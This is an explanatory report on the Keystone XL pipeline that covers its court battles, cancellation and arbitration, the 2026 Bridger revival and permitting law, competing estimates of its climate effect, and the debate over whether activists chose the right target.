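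Morris's rulings sent agencies back to redo their work on Keystone XL, but no judge permanently barred TC Energy from building it. Agencies can usually approve a project again after redoing their work, so the lawsuits alone would probably have only delayed the pipeline and lengthened its environmental statement. The delay mattered because it left the pipeline unfinished at the time of the 2020 election, which made it much easier to cancel than a working pipeline would have been.

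The Dakota Access Pipeline, which runs from North Dakota to Illinois, met protests at least as intense as those against Keystone XL, but it opened in 2017. Three years later a federal judge cancelled its permission to cross the Missouri River and ordered the company to empty the pipeline. An appeals court blocked the shutdown. The Biden administration revoked the Keystone XL permit within hours of taking office but let oil keep flowing through Dakota Access. The legal questions were not identical, but if TC Energy had finished Keystone XL in 2019, Biden could have stopped it only by closing a pipeline that refineries were using, and it is doubtful that he would have done so.

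Campaigners and lawyers could help keep the pipeline unfinished until the 2020 election, so that the winner could still cancel it, but they could not control who won. The strategy needed a sympathetic candidate, and the earlier protests had helped make opposition to Keystone XL an ordinary position for a Democrat by 2020.

### The bill for cancelling

Politicians have exaggerated the number of jobs lost. In December 2026 Trump suggested that some 50,000 workers lost their jobs. The Associated Press found that figure about 50 times too high, which leaves around 1,000. In a letter to Trump, the office of Rep. Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican, said that the cancellation "eliminated overnight" more than 11,000 jobs and $1.6 billion in wages. These figures match the company's forecast for its 2021 workforce, most of whom had not yet started. The cancellation did deprive them of work they might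 have had, though such construction jobs last only a season or two.

Alberta lost about C$1.3 billion. TC Energy wrote off more than that, and sought more than US$15 billion from the United States under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which let foreign investors take a government to an arbitration tribunal. But a new trade agreement had replaced NAFTA on 1 July 2020, more than six months before Biden revoked the permit. The new agreement kept the old procedure open for three years for existing investments, and TC Energy argued that this covered its claim. In July 2024 a majority of the tribunal disagreed. It held that it could hear only complaints about government actions taken while NAFTA was in force, and dismissed the case without deciding whether the revocation was unfair.

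An earlier TC Energy claim did not have this timing problem. In 2016 the company brought a case over Obama's refusal of the permit, also for US$15 billion, and dropped it when Trump granted the permit. Alberta's oil marketing agency brought its own claim over the 2021 revocation and faced the same objection about dates. Because the tribunal based its decision on timing, not on what Biden did, its reasoning offers little reassurance to a government that cancels a project while an investment treaty is in force.

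### The route comes back

The new plan has three parts. South Bow, TC Energy's spin-off, would build the Prairie Connector from Hardisty to the US border, using pipe and other equipment left over from Keystone XL. At the border it would meet the Bridger Pipeline Expansion, a new 647-mile line through Montana to Guernsey, Wyoming. The third part would run from Guernsey to the tanks at Cushing. When *Frankenpipelines* (Blum, 2026) described the plan in May 2026, nobody had said who would build this last stretch. At the end of June, South Bow said it would develop the stretch jointly with Bridger (BNN Bloomberg, *Canada’s South Bow to develop new Wyoming-Oklahoma pipeline project*, 2026). From Cushing, the oil could travel to the Gulf through the finished southern leg of Keystone XL.

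The Bridger line could carry up to 550,000 barrels a day, about two-thirds of what Keystone XL would have carried. Blum gave a lower figure of at least 450,000 for the Canadian section. An industry analyst told Blum that companies "face less resistance when there's already pipe in the ground", and the route seems designed with this in mind. WyoFile (2026) reported that, according to Bridger, more than 70 percent of the line would lie in existing pipeline corridors and none would cross a Native American reservation. The first two sections also stay out of Nebraska, though the third might not.

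Trump signed the presidential permit for Bridger's border crossing on 30 April 2026. The federal Bureau of Land Management promised a fast environmental review. Montana had given the company a waiver that let it omit some financial information and baseline environmental data from its application for a state permit. An environmental group complained on behalf of two residents, and on 22 July the state's environment department withdrew the waiver, as Juhlin (2026) reported in *In Montana, a controversial $2B pipeline hits a speed bump*. Bridger cannot start building without the state permit and final federal approval.

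South Bow invited oil companies to bid for space on the pipeline and obtained binding 20-year commitments, paNOW reported, but South Bow and Bridger have not yet decided to build it. BNN Bloomberg's *Crude pipeline operator South Bow reports quarterly net income of US$99M* (2026), from early November, gave mid-2027 as the expected date for a final investment decision. Until then, South Bow plans to spend US$65 million on preparation in each of 2026 and 2027, a small amount compared with the $2 billion that the Bridger section alone would cost.

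Bridger hopes to break ground as early as July 2027 and finish in late 2028 or early 2029. RBN Energy (2026), an energy consultancy, inferred from an earnings call that South Bow was aiming for the end of 2028. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so a delay of a few months, much shorter than any of the main delays to Keystone XL, could leave the pipeline unfinished when a new president takes office.

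Trump has also made the pipeline part of his trade talks with Canada. Prime Minister Mark Carney had raised the idea with him in 2025, hoping to link energy to relief for Canadian steel and aluminium. In August 2026, after pausing planned tariffs, Trump announced that the two countries had a deal and that Keystone XL "may be awoken from the grave". According to the headline of the Canadian Press story *Trump boasts Keystone XL as trade talk win* (Murray, 2026), it was not clear the project had ever been off the table. That doubt is fair, because Trump had signed the border permit in April and South Bow already had its shippers.

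On 1 November Trump said that Canada would "pay for all of it". paNOW found no evidence for this. Ottawa had committed no money, and Heather Exner-Pirot, an energy specialist at a Canadian think tank, said there had never been any sign that the project needed federal money. The economist Jean-Thomas Bernard doubted that Trump could revive Keystone XL with two years left in office. He pointed out that Trump had approved it before, "and nothing got off the ground".

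### A law to make permits last

On 3 December 2026 Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which changes how the federal government approves large projects and how people can challenge them. He said at the ceremony that what happened to Keystone XL "will never be allowed to happen again" (Corbett, 2026, *‘We’ll get it done,’ Trump says of Keystone XL Pipeline*). Fifteen Democratic senators and 46 House Democrats voted for the law.

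Many of those Democrats wanted to protect wind farms. Trump had revoked permits for wind projects and tried to stop others during construction, and Senate Democrats refused to support a permitting bill unless it limited a president's power to do this. The resulting clause bars federal agencies from rescinding or altering permits, with some exceptions, and it protects oil pipelines as much as wind turbines, according to Heatmap's *What a President Can and Can’t Do Under the Senate Permitting Bill* (2026). While the bill was before Congress, Earthjustice warned in its *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that none of the exceptions covered a permit that a later administration found to be unlawful. Earthjustice, an environmental law firm, opposes the Bridger pipeline, but it praised other parts of the bill, including its help for power lines and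 clean energy.

The clause might not have saved Keystone XL. Biden revoked a permit that a president had signed, and under Trump's 2019 order only the president decides on border crossings. Unless the act defines an agency more broadly than administrative law does, a future president might still be able to revoke Bridger's border permit. The clause would better protect Bridger's other federal approvals, such as permission to cross public land. The House has passed a separate bill that would replace presidential permits with agency certificates, by 224 votes to 203 according to Industrial Info Resources. ENR, a construction magazine, reported that the bill exempts projects that already have a presidential permit, so it would help later pipelines more than Bridger's.

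The act's rules on lawsuits may matter more. People now have 150 days to sue over a federal environmental review, down from as many as six years. If a judge finds the review faulty, the agency must correct it, but the project can go ahead in the meantime. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), the source for these changes, also reports that states now need clear and convincing evidence to refuse a project over water quality.

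Under these rules, Morris could have found the same faults in the State Department's review in 2018, but he could not have used them to stop construction. His 2020 ruling rested on the Endangered Species Act, so the new limits might not have prevented it. Montana can also still apply its own law on large pipelines. Opponents can still delay the new line in some ways, but they have lost the one that made TC Energy miss the 2019 construction season.

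### A quieter opposition

In 2011 President Obama needed the votes of the pipeline's opponents, and they could remind him of his promises. Trump cannot run again and has made no climate promises that anyone could hold him to, so a sit-in outside the White House would give him little reason to change his mind. Opponents of the new line, including the Montana Environmental Information Center and WildEarth Guardians, have so far worked mainly through lawyers and state regulators. An Earthjustice lawyer told WyoFile that the biggest concern was the risk of spills.

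Bridger's record makes this a serious argument. Bridger and its sister companies spilled more than 50,000 gallons of crude into the Yellowstone River in 2015, contaminating a Montana city's drinking water, and more than 600,000 gallons in North Dakota the following year. They later agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle a federal lawsuit over the two spills. Bridger says it has since developed better leak detection and would drill 30 to 40 feet beneath the major rivers. These measures partly address the concern about spills, but not the objection to the oil itself, which turned a local dispute into a national one in 2011.

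Landowners have changed sides, or at least those in eastern Montana differ from those in Nebraska. *In eastern Montana, Bridger Pipeline carries both promise and risk* (Juhlin, Mabie and colleagues, 2026) reports that ranching there is financially risky and that many people see the pipeline as a safe source of income. They remember Keystone XL partly for the income it never brought. Nearby tribal leaders are worried about a spill, although the route avoids their reservations. The Cowboy and Indian Alliance depended on ranchers and tribes wanting the same thing, and in eastern Montana many of them do not. If the last section goes through Nebraska, the old opponents could return.

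### How long one official's decision lasts

The campaign won twice through a president's decision, and each time the next president, from the other party, made a permit possible again. Obama's refusal lasted 16 months, while Biden's revocation kept a replacement pipeline from getting a border permit for just over five years. The revocation did more damage mainly because TC Energy abandoned the project within five months. After the 2015 refusal, the company had waited and applied again. By 2021 it had spent far more and faced at least four years of an administration opposed to the pipeline.

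The two decisions still delayed the oil for a long time. TransCanada planned to open Keystone XL in 2012, and the smaller replacement will open at the end of 2028 at the earliest, if the companies decide to build it. The 2021 cancellation also affects investors. South Bow's chief executive, Bevin Wirzba, said in August that "permit durability remains a key requirement", CP24 (2026) reported, and in November the company was still waiting for more durable permits before speeding up its spending. After one president has cancelled a pipeline, a company will want better protection against the next president doing the same, even when the current one is eager to help. This makes the project more expensive and may stop it.

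But a company that is refused a permit can apply again under a friendlier president, as often as it can afford to, whereas opponents have very little chance of closing a pipeline once it is built. The opponents of Keystone XL therefore had to prevent its completion under every president who supported it, while the company needed only one who stayed in office long enough for it to finish. Trump's first term was too short, partly because the courts stopped construction. South Bow and Bridger have just over two years of his second term left, and courts will find it harder to delay them over flaws in their environmental review.

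## How much carbon was at stake?

Estimates of Keystone XL's effect on the climate ranged from a slight benefit to 190 million tonnes of extra greenhouse gases a year, mostly because people disagreed about what to count. Some counted all the carbon in the oil sands, and others counted the emissions from the oil the pipeline would carry. Economists wanted to count incremental emissions, meaning emissions with the pipeline minus emissions without it. Incremental emissions measure how much a campaign would achieve by stopping the pipeline, but they are the hardest to estimate because they depend on what oil companies, railways and drivers would have done without it.

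### All the oil in Alberta

James Hansen, the NASA scientist whose "game over" warning had impressed McKibben, was talking about the whole deposit. He also called it "the biggest carbon bomb on the planet", according to Skeptical Science's *Alberta's bitumen sands*. In September 2011, a few weeks after the White House sit-ins, the Canadian climate scientists Neil Swart and Andrew Weaver submitted a paper calculating how much the world would warm if people burned all the fuel in various fossil fuel deposits, including this one.

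Burning all the oil in the Alberta sands would warm the planet by about 0.36°C, roughly half the warming of the past century, according to Scientific American's *Should the Canadian Oil Sands Be Developed?* But most of that oil would cost too much to extract. Weaver estimated that burning the economically viable reserve would add 0.03°C, and burning the part under active development would add 0.01°C. Some journalists then called the oil sands' effect negligible. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, disputed both "negligible" and "carbon bomb".

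At full capacity, Keystone XL would have needed more than 500 years to carry the viable reserve of about 170 billion barrels. In 50 years, a common assumption for a pipeline's working life, it would have carried about 15 billion barrels, or 9 percent of the reserve. Scaling Weaver's figure down to that share gives about 0.003°C of warming, assuming people burned just as much oil from elsewhere. Hansen could therefore be right about the deposit, but little would follow about the pipeline unless stopping it would also keep much of the remaining oil in the ground.

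### The oil in the pipeline

For its 2014 review, the State Department used life-cycle assessment, which adds up a fuel's emissions at every stage from extraction to the car exhaust. It took most of its data from four studies published in 2008 and 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of these, by a US Department of Energy laboratory, found that petrol from oil sands produced 106.3 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) per megajoule of energy, about 17 percent more than the 91 grams from the average fuel sold in the United States in 2005. CO2e is a unit that combines different greenhouse gases according to their warming effect.

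The figure is only seventeen percent because most of a barrel's emissions come from burning the finished fuel, and these are about the same for every crude. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, estimated in 2012 that extraction alone produced about twice as much carbon for oil from the sands as for conventional crude.

The State Department estimated that 830,000 barrels a day of oil sands crude would produce gross emissions of 147 to 168 million tonnes of CO2e a year, equal to 2.2 to 2.6 percent of US emissions at the time. The estimate assumes a pipeline full of oil sands crude, but TransCanada's firm contracts included 65,000 barrels a day of lighter Bakken oil alongside 555,000 of Canadian heavy crude.

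The department then compared this oil with the crudes it might replace in Gulf Coast refineries, such as heavy oil from Venezuela and Mexico. The same volume of those crudes would produce 124 to 159 million tonnes. Depending on the crude and the study, switching to oil sands would add between 1.3 and 27.4 million tonnes a year. (Subtracting one range from the other does not give these numbers, because the department made the comparison separately for each crude and each study.)

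The department expected Keystone XL to change emissions very little. Both sides often quoted the range of 1.3 to 27.4 million tonnes as the official estimate of the pipeline's effect. That range describes a rather artificial case, in which the pipeline causes Alberta to produce an extra 830,000 barrels a day and producers elsewhere cut their output by exactly the same amount. The department thought the extra production in Alberta was unlikely.

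If the same oil reached the same refineries without Keystone XL, only the emissions from transporting it would differ. In its environmental review, the State Department estimated that operating the alternatives, which relied on trains, would emit 28 to 42 percent more than operating the pipeline. The Government of Canada (2014) welcomed the review and said that not building the project "would result in emissions that are 28 to 42 percent higher". It did not mention that the percentages covered only transport, which is a small part of the oil's total emissions.

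### Why the State Department expected so little change

*Assessing the Greenhouse Gas Emissions Impact of New Fossil Fuel Infrastructure* (2013), a Stockholm Environment Institute briefing, named the competing ways of counting a project's emissions. A "literalist" counts all the carbon in the fuel that the project handles. A "fatalist" assumes that the world will burn the same amount of fuel with or without the project. An "economist" asks how the project would change prices, and how much more fuel people would then use.

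SEI put the State Department's work in the fatalist group. In 2010 the department's consultants, EnSys, had found that Western Canada would produce the same amount of oil under every pipeline scenario they tested except one in which no new pipeline of any kind opened after 2010. In that case, world emissions would be 20 million tonnes lower in 2030 than with Keystone XL.

The 2014 review tested the conclusion more thoroughly, with 16 scenarios. These combined four sets of assumptions about oil supply and demand with four about pipelines:

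- companies could build pipelines freely
- no new pipelines could cross the US border, but Canada could build lines to its own coasts
- new lines could cross the border, but not run to Canada's coasts
- nobody could build or expand any pipeline out of Western Canada

In the last case, the oil went by train. The extra cost reduced what producers received by up to $8 a barrel, which the department thought most of them could afford. It estimated that new wells in the oil sands, which mostly use steam to loosen the bitumen underground, would break even at an oil price of about $65 to $70 a barrel. New mines needed $80 to $85, or $90 to $100 if they also processed the bitumen into lighter oil. The main US benchmark price was $97.55 on the day the department published the review. An $8 loss would have hurt some mines even at that price, but the department expected there to be enough of the cheaper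 wells to meet the growth forecasts.

This argument depended on trains carrying a lot of oil. Terminals in Western Canada could load about 700,000 barrels a day, and the department expected capacity to pass 1.1 million by the end of 2014. Critics pointed out that rail cars for bitumen need heating and carry less per load because the oil is heavy. Goldman Sachs expected rail capacity to peak at 500,000 barrels a day over the next three or four years and to be used mostly for lighter oil. The International Energy Agency warned that without new pipelines, and Keystone XL in particular, the industry would grow more slowly and keep selling its oil at a discount.

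The department had been less certain a year earlier. Its 2013 draft estimated that a shortage of pipelines could reduce oil sands production by 2 to 4 percent and emissions by up to 5.3 million tonnes a year. The final version had a much more detailed market analysis but did not estimate emissions for any of its 16 scenarios.

### The exception for cheap oil

According to the review, however, pipelines would matter a great deal if oil stayed at around $65 to $75 a barrel and companies could not build or expand other pipelines either. The extra cost of rail could then make many new wells unprofitable, and production might fall by more than Keystone XL's entire capacity. At higher prices most projects would go ahead anyway, and at lower prices many would fail even with a pipeline.

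Michael Levi, an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this the most important part of the review but doubted that it would happen. He argued in *The Most Important Part of the Keystone XL Environmental Impact Statement* that forecasters who expected cheap oil did so partly because they expected so much of it to come from Canada. If that oil stayed in the ground, the world price would rise again and make some of the Canadian projects profitable. Levi still thought the pipeline would have a small effect on the climate.

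Within a year oil had fallen to about $50 a barrel, and in February 2015 the EPA advised the State Department to revisit the question. The agency reasoned that the more expensive alternatives to a pipeline might no longer be worth using, so some of the oil would stay in the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA gives Obama new reason to reject Keystone pipeline* (2015). U.S. News (2015) reported that the EPA said Keystone XL would "result in increased oil sands production" compared with what would otherwise happen.

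To estimate the size of the effect, the EPA used the top of the State Department's old range. BloombergNEF's *Keystone Foes Say U.S. EPA Comment on Oil Prices All Obama Needs* reported that the agency compared 27 million tonnes a year to the emissions of 7.8 coal-fired power plants, and added that this was about half of one percent of the US total. Engineering News' *TransCanada disagrees with EPA argument regarding Keystone XL pipeline* reported that TransCanada's chief executive rejected the idea that the pipeline would increase production at lower prices.

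The EPA was right that the State Department's main forecast depended on an oil price that no longer held. But at $50 a barrel, oil was below the range in which the department expected pipelines to matter most, and few companies would start a new oil sands project with or without Keystone XL. The EPA's argument would have been stronger if oil had settled at $70. Companies plan these projects to run for decades, though, so their decisions depended on the price they expected in the long run, which nobody knew.

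### What an extra barrel does to the world market

The State Department and the EPA were arguing about how much oil Alberta would produce. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus, researchers at SEI, asked how extra production there would affect oil use in the rest of the world. They examined the question first in a working paper, *Greenhouse gas emissions implications of the Keystone XL pipeline* (2013), and then in a short article in Nature Climate Change, *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets* (2014).

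When a new source adds oil to the market, the price falls until someone buys it. Some of the new oil replaces oil from other producers, who pump less because the price is lower. Consumers burn the rest on top of what they used before. The split depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which other producers change their output when the price changes by 1 percent, and the elasticity of demand is the same thing for consumers. Treating both as positive numbers, the extra consumption for each added barrel is:

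demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

Erickson and Lazarus used 0.2 for demand and 0.13 for supply, which gives 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.13), or about 0.6. For every ten barrels Alberta added, the world would burn about six more and other producers would pump about four fewer.

The same numbers give the effect on the price. Assumed world consumption in 2020 is 96.62 million barrels a day, at $101 a barrel. An extra 830,000 barrels a day is 0.86 percent of that. Dividing 0.86 by 0.33 shows that the price falls by about 2.6 percent, or a little under $3. At the lower price, consumers use about 500,000 more barrels a day, and other producers supply about 330,000 fewer.

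The middle of the State Department's range for emissions from a full pipeline of oil sands crude is about 158 million tonnes a year, compared with about 142 million for the same volume of other crude. If other producers cut 0.4 barrels for each new one, they avoid 0.4 × 142, or about 57 million tonnes, so the net increase is about 100 million tonnes. Allowing for differences between crudes, the increase is roughly 90 to 110 million tonnes, close to the maximum of 110 million that Erickson and Lazarus published. Their maximum is about four times the top of the department's range, because the department assumed that other producers would cut a full barrel for each new one.

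Erickson said in *Keystone XL, global oil supplies, and climate implications of fossil fuel infrastructure* (Davis, 2014) that the department had mentioned their working paper only in a footnote, without discussing the effect on prices. The pair's published range started at zero, for the case where all of the oil would reach the market anyway. They did not claim that Keystone XL would add 830,000 barrels a day, and Lazarus called the link between the pipeline and production a "speculative question".

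### The objections

Levi replied with *A New Keystone XL Paper is Probably Wrong*. He agreed that the State Department had been too quick to assume that more Canadian oil would not increase world consumption. But he thought the SEI estimate was almost certainly too high, partly because it treated oil as an ordinary competitive market. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that includes Saudi Arabia, sometimes holds back production to support the price. If it responded to more Canadian oil by pumping less, consumption would rise by less than 0.6 barrels. Levi thought it implausible that OPEC would cancel out the whole increase, as the department's analysis implied, and even less plausible that it would not react at all.

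Levi also questioned the supply elasticity of 0.13. Erickson and Lazarus had taken it from a point on a consultancy's chart of production costs where extra oil was very expensive and producers responded little to price. But they thought Keystone XL might raise production because of the State Department's exception for oil at $65 to $75 a barrel. Based on the same chart, producers would respond much more strongly at those prices, and Levi estimated an elasticity of about 1.

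This was a fair criticism. In *A critique of our Keystone paper is probably not precisely correct, either* (Lazarus and Erickson, 2014), the SEI researchers calculated that the elasticity at those prices was about 0.85. The formula then gives 0.2 ÷ 1.05, or 0.19 extra barrels of consumption for each new one, and their maximum fell from 110 million tonnes to 54 million. That is still twice the top of the State Department's range. They kept 0.13 as their central estimate of the elasticity because it matched official forecasts of oil use.

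Andrew Leach, an energy economist at the University of Alberta, objected to the first step. His Maclean's article, *A paper on Keystone’s climate impacts would fail Econ 101*, used an example in which shipping a barrel to the Gulf costs $7.50 by pipeline and $15 by rail. If the industry already uses trains for its last and most expensive barrels, a company considering producing one more barrel has to pay the rail price with or without Keystone XL. The pipeline makes its customers richer but does not cause anyone to produce more. This reasoning holds only if trains can always take another barrel at about the same price.

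Andy Skuce, a geologist writing for Skeptical Science in September 2014, pointed out that about a quarter of the liquid in the pipeline would be light oil, added to make the bitumen flow. Refineries would separate and reuse much of it, so it should not count as new supply. This reduces the SEI maximum to 75–80 million tonnes. Skuce thought the true figure was probably in the lower half of the 0 to 110 million range. Levi expected the figure to be much closer to the State Department's than to SEI's.

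Later research supports the SEI researchers on the world market, though not on how much the pipeline would add to production. In *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) derived a more general version of the formula and ran it with many elasticities and types of oil. In a 2024 update, they estimated that keeping a barrel of oil sands crude in the ground reduces world emissions by about 350 kilograms (95 percent range 170 to 520), roughly half of the barrel's gross emissions of 650 kilograms. For 830,000 barrels a day, 350 kilograms a barrel comes to about 106 million tonnes a year, very close to the 2014 figure. But this estimate is for oil that stays in the ground, and blocking a pipeline keeps it there only if the oil has no other way out.

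### From none of the oil to all of it

The answer therefore depends mainly on how much of the oil would have stayed in the ground without Keystone XL. The table uses the midpoints of the State Department's ranges and omits Skuce's correction for light oil, which would lower every figure. The last column uses the supply elasticity of 0.85 that Lazarus and Erickson calculated for cheaper oil.

| Share of the flow that is new production | New oil sands output (barrels a day) | Extra emissions a year, central case | Share of 2012 US emissions, central case | Extra emissions a year, cheaper oil |
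|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | about 0 | 0% | about 0 |
| A quarter | 210,000 | 25 million tonnes | 0.4% | 11 million tonnes |
| Half | 415,000 | 50 million tonnes | 0.8% | 21 million tonnes |
| All | 830,000 | 100 million tonnes | 1.5% | 43 million tonnes |

The world emits roughly 50 billion tonnes a year, so even the bottom row is only about 0.2 percent of the total. It is larger relative to other climate policies. Erickson and Lazarus compared their maximum with new standards for American power plants, which they expected to save 160 to 575 million tonnes in 2020, according to Scientific American's *Keystone XL Would Increase Greenhouse Gas Pollution*. Stopping the pipeline would have saved well over half of that low estimate if all of the oil were new, and about a sixth of it if a quarter were new.

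The estimates of 190 million tonnes did not subtract anything for substitution. John Abraham, writing in the Guardian, added up the emissions from producing, refining and burning all the oil the pipeline would carry. Skuce thought Abraham might turn out to be nearly right in the long run, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that it hardly matters when people emit it. If Saudi Arabia pumps less this year because of Canadian oil, he argued, it will probably sell the same oil later.

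But the same argument applies to Alberta. Oil that stays in the ground because there is no pipeline can also come out later, when somebody builds one. The reduction is permanent only if demand for oil falls before then. Skuce answered that companies might never start expensive oil sands projects if they expected strict climate policies, whereas they would almost certainly use up the world's cheaper conventional oil. This is a reasonable argument that a long delay in Alberta is worth more than one in Saudi Arabia, but it does not justify counting every barrel.

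### What happened to the oil

Keystone XL never opened, but oil sands production still rose from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2015 to roughly 3.5 million in the mid-2020s, an increase larger than the pipeline's capacity. Canada's total crude exports rose from about 3 million barrels a day to about 4 million.

Much of the extra oil eventually went through other pipelines. In October 2021 Enbridge finished replacing its Line 3 from Alberta to Wisconsin, which raised the line's capacity by about 370,000 barrels a day. The Trans Mountain expansion, from Alberta to the Pacific coast, added another 590,000 in May 2024. Together they added more capacity than Keystone XL would have. On this evidence, the State Department was largely right about the long run.

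The State Department was much less accurate about the years in between. It had expected that a severe shortage of pipelines would cost producers up to $8 a barrel. In autumn 2018, with the pipelines full, the discount on Canadian heavy crude rose above $40. Some discount is normal because heavy oil costs more to refine, but it is usually a fraction of that. Alberta's government responded to the shortage by ordering companies to cut production by 325,000 barrels a day from January 2019, then relaxed the limits over the following two years.

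Trains helped, but slowly. Exports by rail more than doubled during 2018, to about 350,000 barrels a day in December, and peaked at about 412,000 in February 2020. That peak was about half of Keystone XL's capacity and far below the loading terminals' nominal capacity. Leach's example assumed that a company could always send its next barrel by train, but in late 2018 companies often could not move an extra barrel except at a ruinous price.

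If Obama had approved Keystone XL in November 2015, it might have opened by 2018, since the department expected construction to take about two years after the final approvals. Alberta would then probably have had no reason to order the cuts. The first cut equaled about two-fifths of the pipeline's capacity. In the table's central case, that much oil would add around 40 million tonnes over a full year. The real effect was probably smaller. Alberta soon began to loosen the limits, and OPEC and its allies, which were already holding back production in 2019 to support the price, could have offset more Canadian oil by holding back a little more. Levi had raised that possibility without predicting how they would react.

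It is harder to say how many new projects companies gave up because of the pipeline shortage. Skuce mentioned Total's Joslyn mine, an $11 billion project that the company shelved in 2014 because of its costs. It would have produced 160,000 barrels a day, enough to fill about a quarter of Keystone XL once diluted. In 2015 Shell abandoned its half-built Carmon Creek project, which would have produced 80,000 barrels a day, and named the lack of pipelines as one reason. But oil prices had halved by then, and Shell was cancelling projects in other countries too. The benchmark US price averaged less than $75 in every year from 2015 to 2021, and for most of that time it was below $65, the level at which the department expected many projects to fail regardless of transport.

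The growth in production is also weaker evidence for substitution than it seems. Many of the mines and wells that opened before 2019 had been approved when oil cost around $100 a barrel, and once companies had spent billions on construction, it made sense to finish. Later growth came mostly from getting more out of existing sites. In 2014 the Canadian industry expected production to grow by about four times the volume of Keystone XL by 2030, but by the mid-2020s it had grown by well under half that amount. Cheap oil explains much of the shortfall, and scarce pipelines could explain some of the rest, but the production figures alone cannot show how much.

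The other pipelines were not certain to open either. Northern Gateway, which would have carried 525,000 barrels a day to the Pacific, lost its federal approval in 2016, and TransCanada dropped the 1.1-million-barrel Energy East line the following year. The Canadian government had to buy Trans Mountain in 2018 to get the expansion built. If Keystone XL had been running, the government might have seen less need to buy Trans Mountain, in which case one pipeline partly replaced the other. Or Canada might have ended up with both pipelines and produced more oil. Oil companies have already signed 20-year contracts for space on the proposed Bridger route, so they evidently expect to need more pipeline capacity than they have now.

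The evidence makes both ends of the range from 0 to 110 million tonnes hard to defend. Companies found other ways to export more oil than Keystone XL would have carried, so its absence is very unlikely to have kept 830,000 barrels a day in the ground for long. But for some years around 2019, Alberta held back oil that it could not ship. The record best fits a reduction of up to a few tens of millions of tonnes a year in that period, and less after the other pipelines opened. The total could be larger if the pipeline shortage also stopped projects that would have run for decades.

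## Was Keystone XL the wrong target?

In August 2013 David Victor, a climate policy expert at the University of California, San Diego, told the journal Nature that blocking Keystone XL was "a waste of time" as a serious climate strategy, but that "as a strategy for arousing passion, it is dynamite." Grist's *Is Keystone XL a distraction from more important climate fights?* reprinted the remark for environmentalist readers, many of whom opposed the pipeline. Most people on both sides agreed with at least one of these claims. They disagreed about whether the pipeline was a sensible focus for that passion, and about what environmentalists gave up by focusing on it.

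### Pipelines and power plants

The best-known attack on the campaign came from Jonathan Chait, a liberal columnist at New York magazine, in October 2013. He had read a New Yorker article in which several of the campaign's backers admitted they had needed something to rally people around. "You have to have a thing," said an adviser to Tom Steyer, a billionaire who helped fund the campaign. Chait thought they were using the pipeline to build a movement when they should have been building a movement to win something important.

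Chait thought carbon emissions from existing power plants were a better target. The Environmental Protection Agency could limit them without a vote in Congress, and NRDC had published a plan for doing so. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Keystone and Movement-Building* (2013) quotes his figures that the pipeline would add between 0.06 and 0.3 percent to US emissions, while NRDC's plan would cut them by 10 percent. In a later column, quoted in The Week's *How the anti-Keystone movement can win*, he put the pipeline's added emissions at 18.7 million tonnes a year and the cuts from the rules at 200 to 500 million.

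He was right about the numbers. Even the Stockholm researchers' contested maximum of 110 million tonnes for the pipeline is little more than half of his low figure for the rules. Most of his opponents accepted the comparison but thought it was irrelevant. David Roberts, who wrote about climate politics for Grist, called it a "category error" in *Activism and policy are not the same thing*. He argued that policy is meant to cut carbon, whereas activists are trying to persuade people, organise them and shift political power. He agreed that a carbon tax would do more than blocking one pipeline, but argued that the critics had to show that campaigning for the tax would be better activism.

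Roberts went too far when he called the carbon comparison irrelevant. If two campaigns would recruit equally well, the one that saves more carbon is better. Ryan Cooper, another defender of the campaign, conceded something like this in Washington Monthly. He wrote that mass climate protests against Snickers bars would not be worth holding, but he thought Keystone XL was "easily good enough".

Chait's conclusion follows if one accepts the value judgment that a campaign should be assessed by the carbon it saves directly. Someone who also cares about movement capacity must also know what the protesters would have done without a pipeline to oppose.

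### Would the same people have worked on the rules?

In *The Virtues of Being Unreasonable on Keystone* (Common Dreams, 2013), Roberts argued that a campaign that achieves nothing is merely unproductive. To call it counterproductive, as the journalist Andrew Revkin had, he said a critic must name the better effort it displaced and explain how. Revkin had called the pipeline a distraction without saying from what. The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet thought the fight limited Obama's ability to broker a deal, and Roberts asked what deal that was and with whom.

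The political scientist Scott Lemieux, replying to Chait at Lawyers, Guns & Money, argued that the real choice was probably between a large movement against Keystone XL and no large movement at all. Nobody can stop climate change alone, and the benefits of trying are distant and widely shared, while the costs fall now on powerful industries. Under these conditions people tend to leave the work to others, and a vivid symbol can help overcome this. Cooper made the point by imagining the chant at a march for Chait's alternative, which would demand more stringent regulations on existing coal plants after an extraordinarily complicated rule-writing process.

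There is some evidence for this view. Large environmental groups and some big companies supported the 2009 climate bill, but Common Dreams' *Keystone XL and Necessity Activism* (2012) notes that it had no vocal public support. In 2010, 350.org organised small rallies across the country to celebrate local climate solutions. Roberts, in another article carried by Common Dreams (2013), could not remember the rallies having much lasting effect, and asked whether anyone would march in the streets for a research park.

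The defenders made their case look stronger than it was by comparing the pipeline with the dullest alternatives, such as a march for a regulation. People also protest against coal plants, which have smoke, neighbours, and owners who can be blamed, and which were a much larger source of carbon. In March 2009 McKibben and Hansen had joined a big demonstration at the coal-burning plant that heated the Capitol, and the Sierra Club's local campaigns had already stopped many new plants. But coal had no single pending decision by the president that people in every state could try to influence, which may be why it never produced a national protest as large as the one over Keystone XL.

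NRDC published its power-plant plan just after the 2012 election, as Chait acknowledged, more than a year after the White House sit-ins. Nobody could have campaigned for it in 2011, so his objection applies only to the effort people put into Keystone XL from 2013 onwards.

By then, whether effort could be redirected depended on what kind it was. A student willing to go to jail over a pipeline might have had no interest in a regulation, but money and professional staff are much easier to move. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Overplaying pipeline issue* (2014), Steyer spent millions on television advertisements that backed environmentalist Democrats and attacked the pipeline. He could have spent all of that money promoting the power-plant rules. NRDC lawyers could likewise have used the hours they spent on the pipeline to work on coal.

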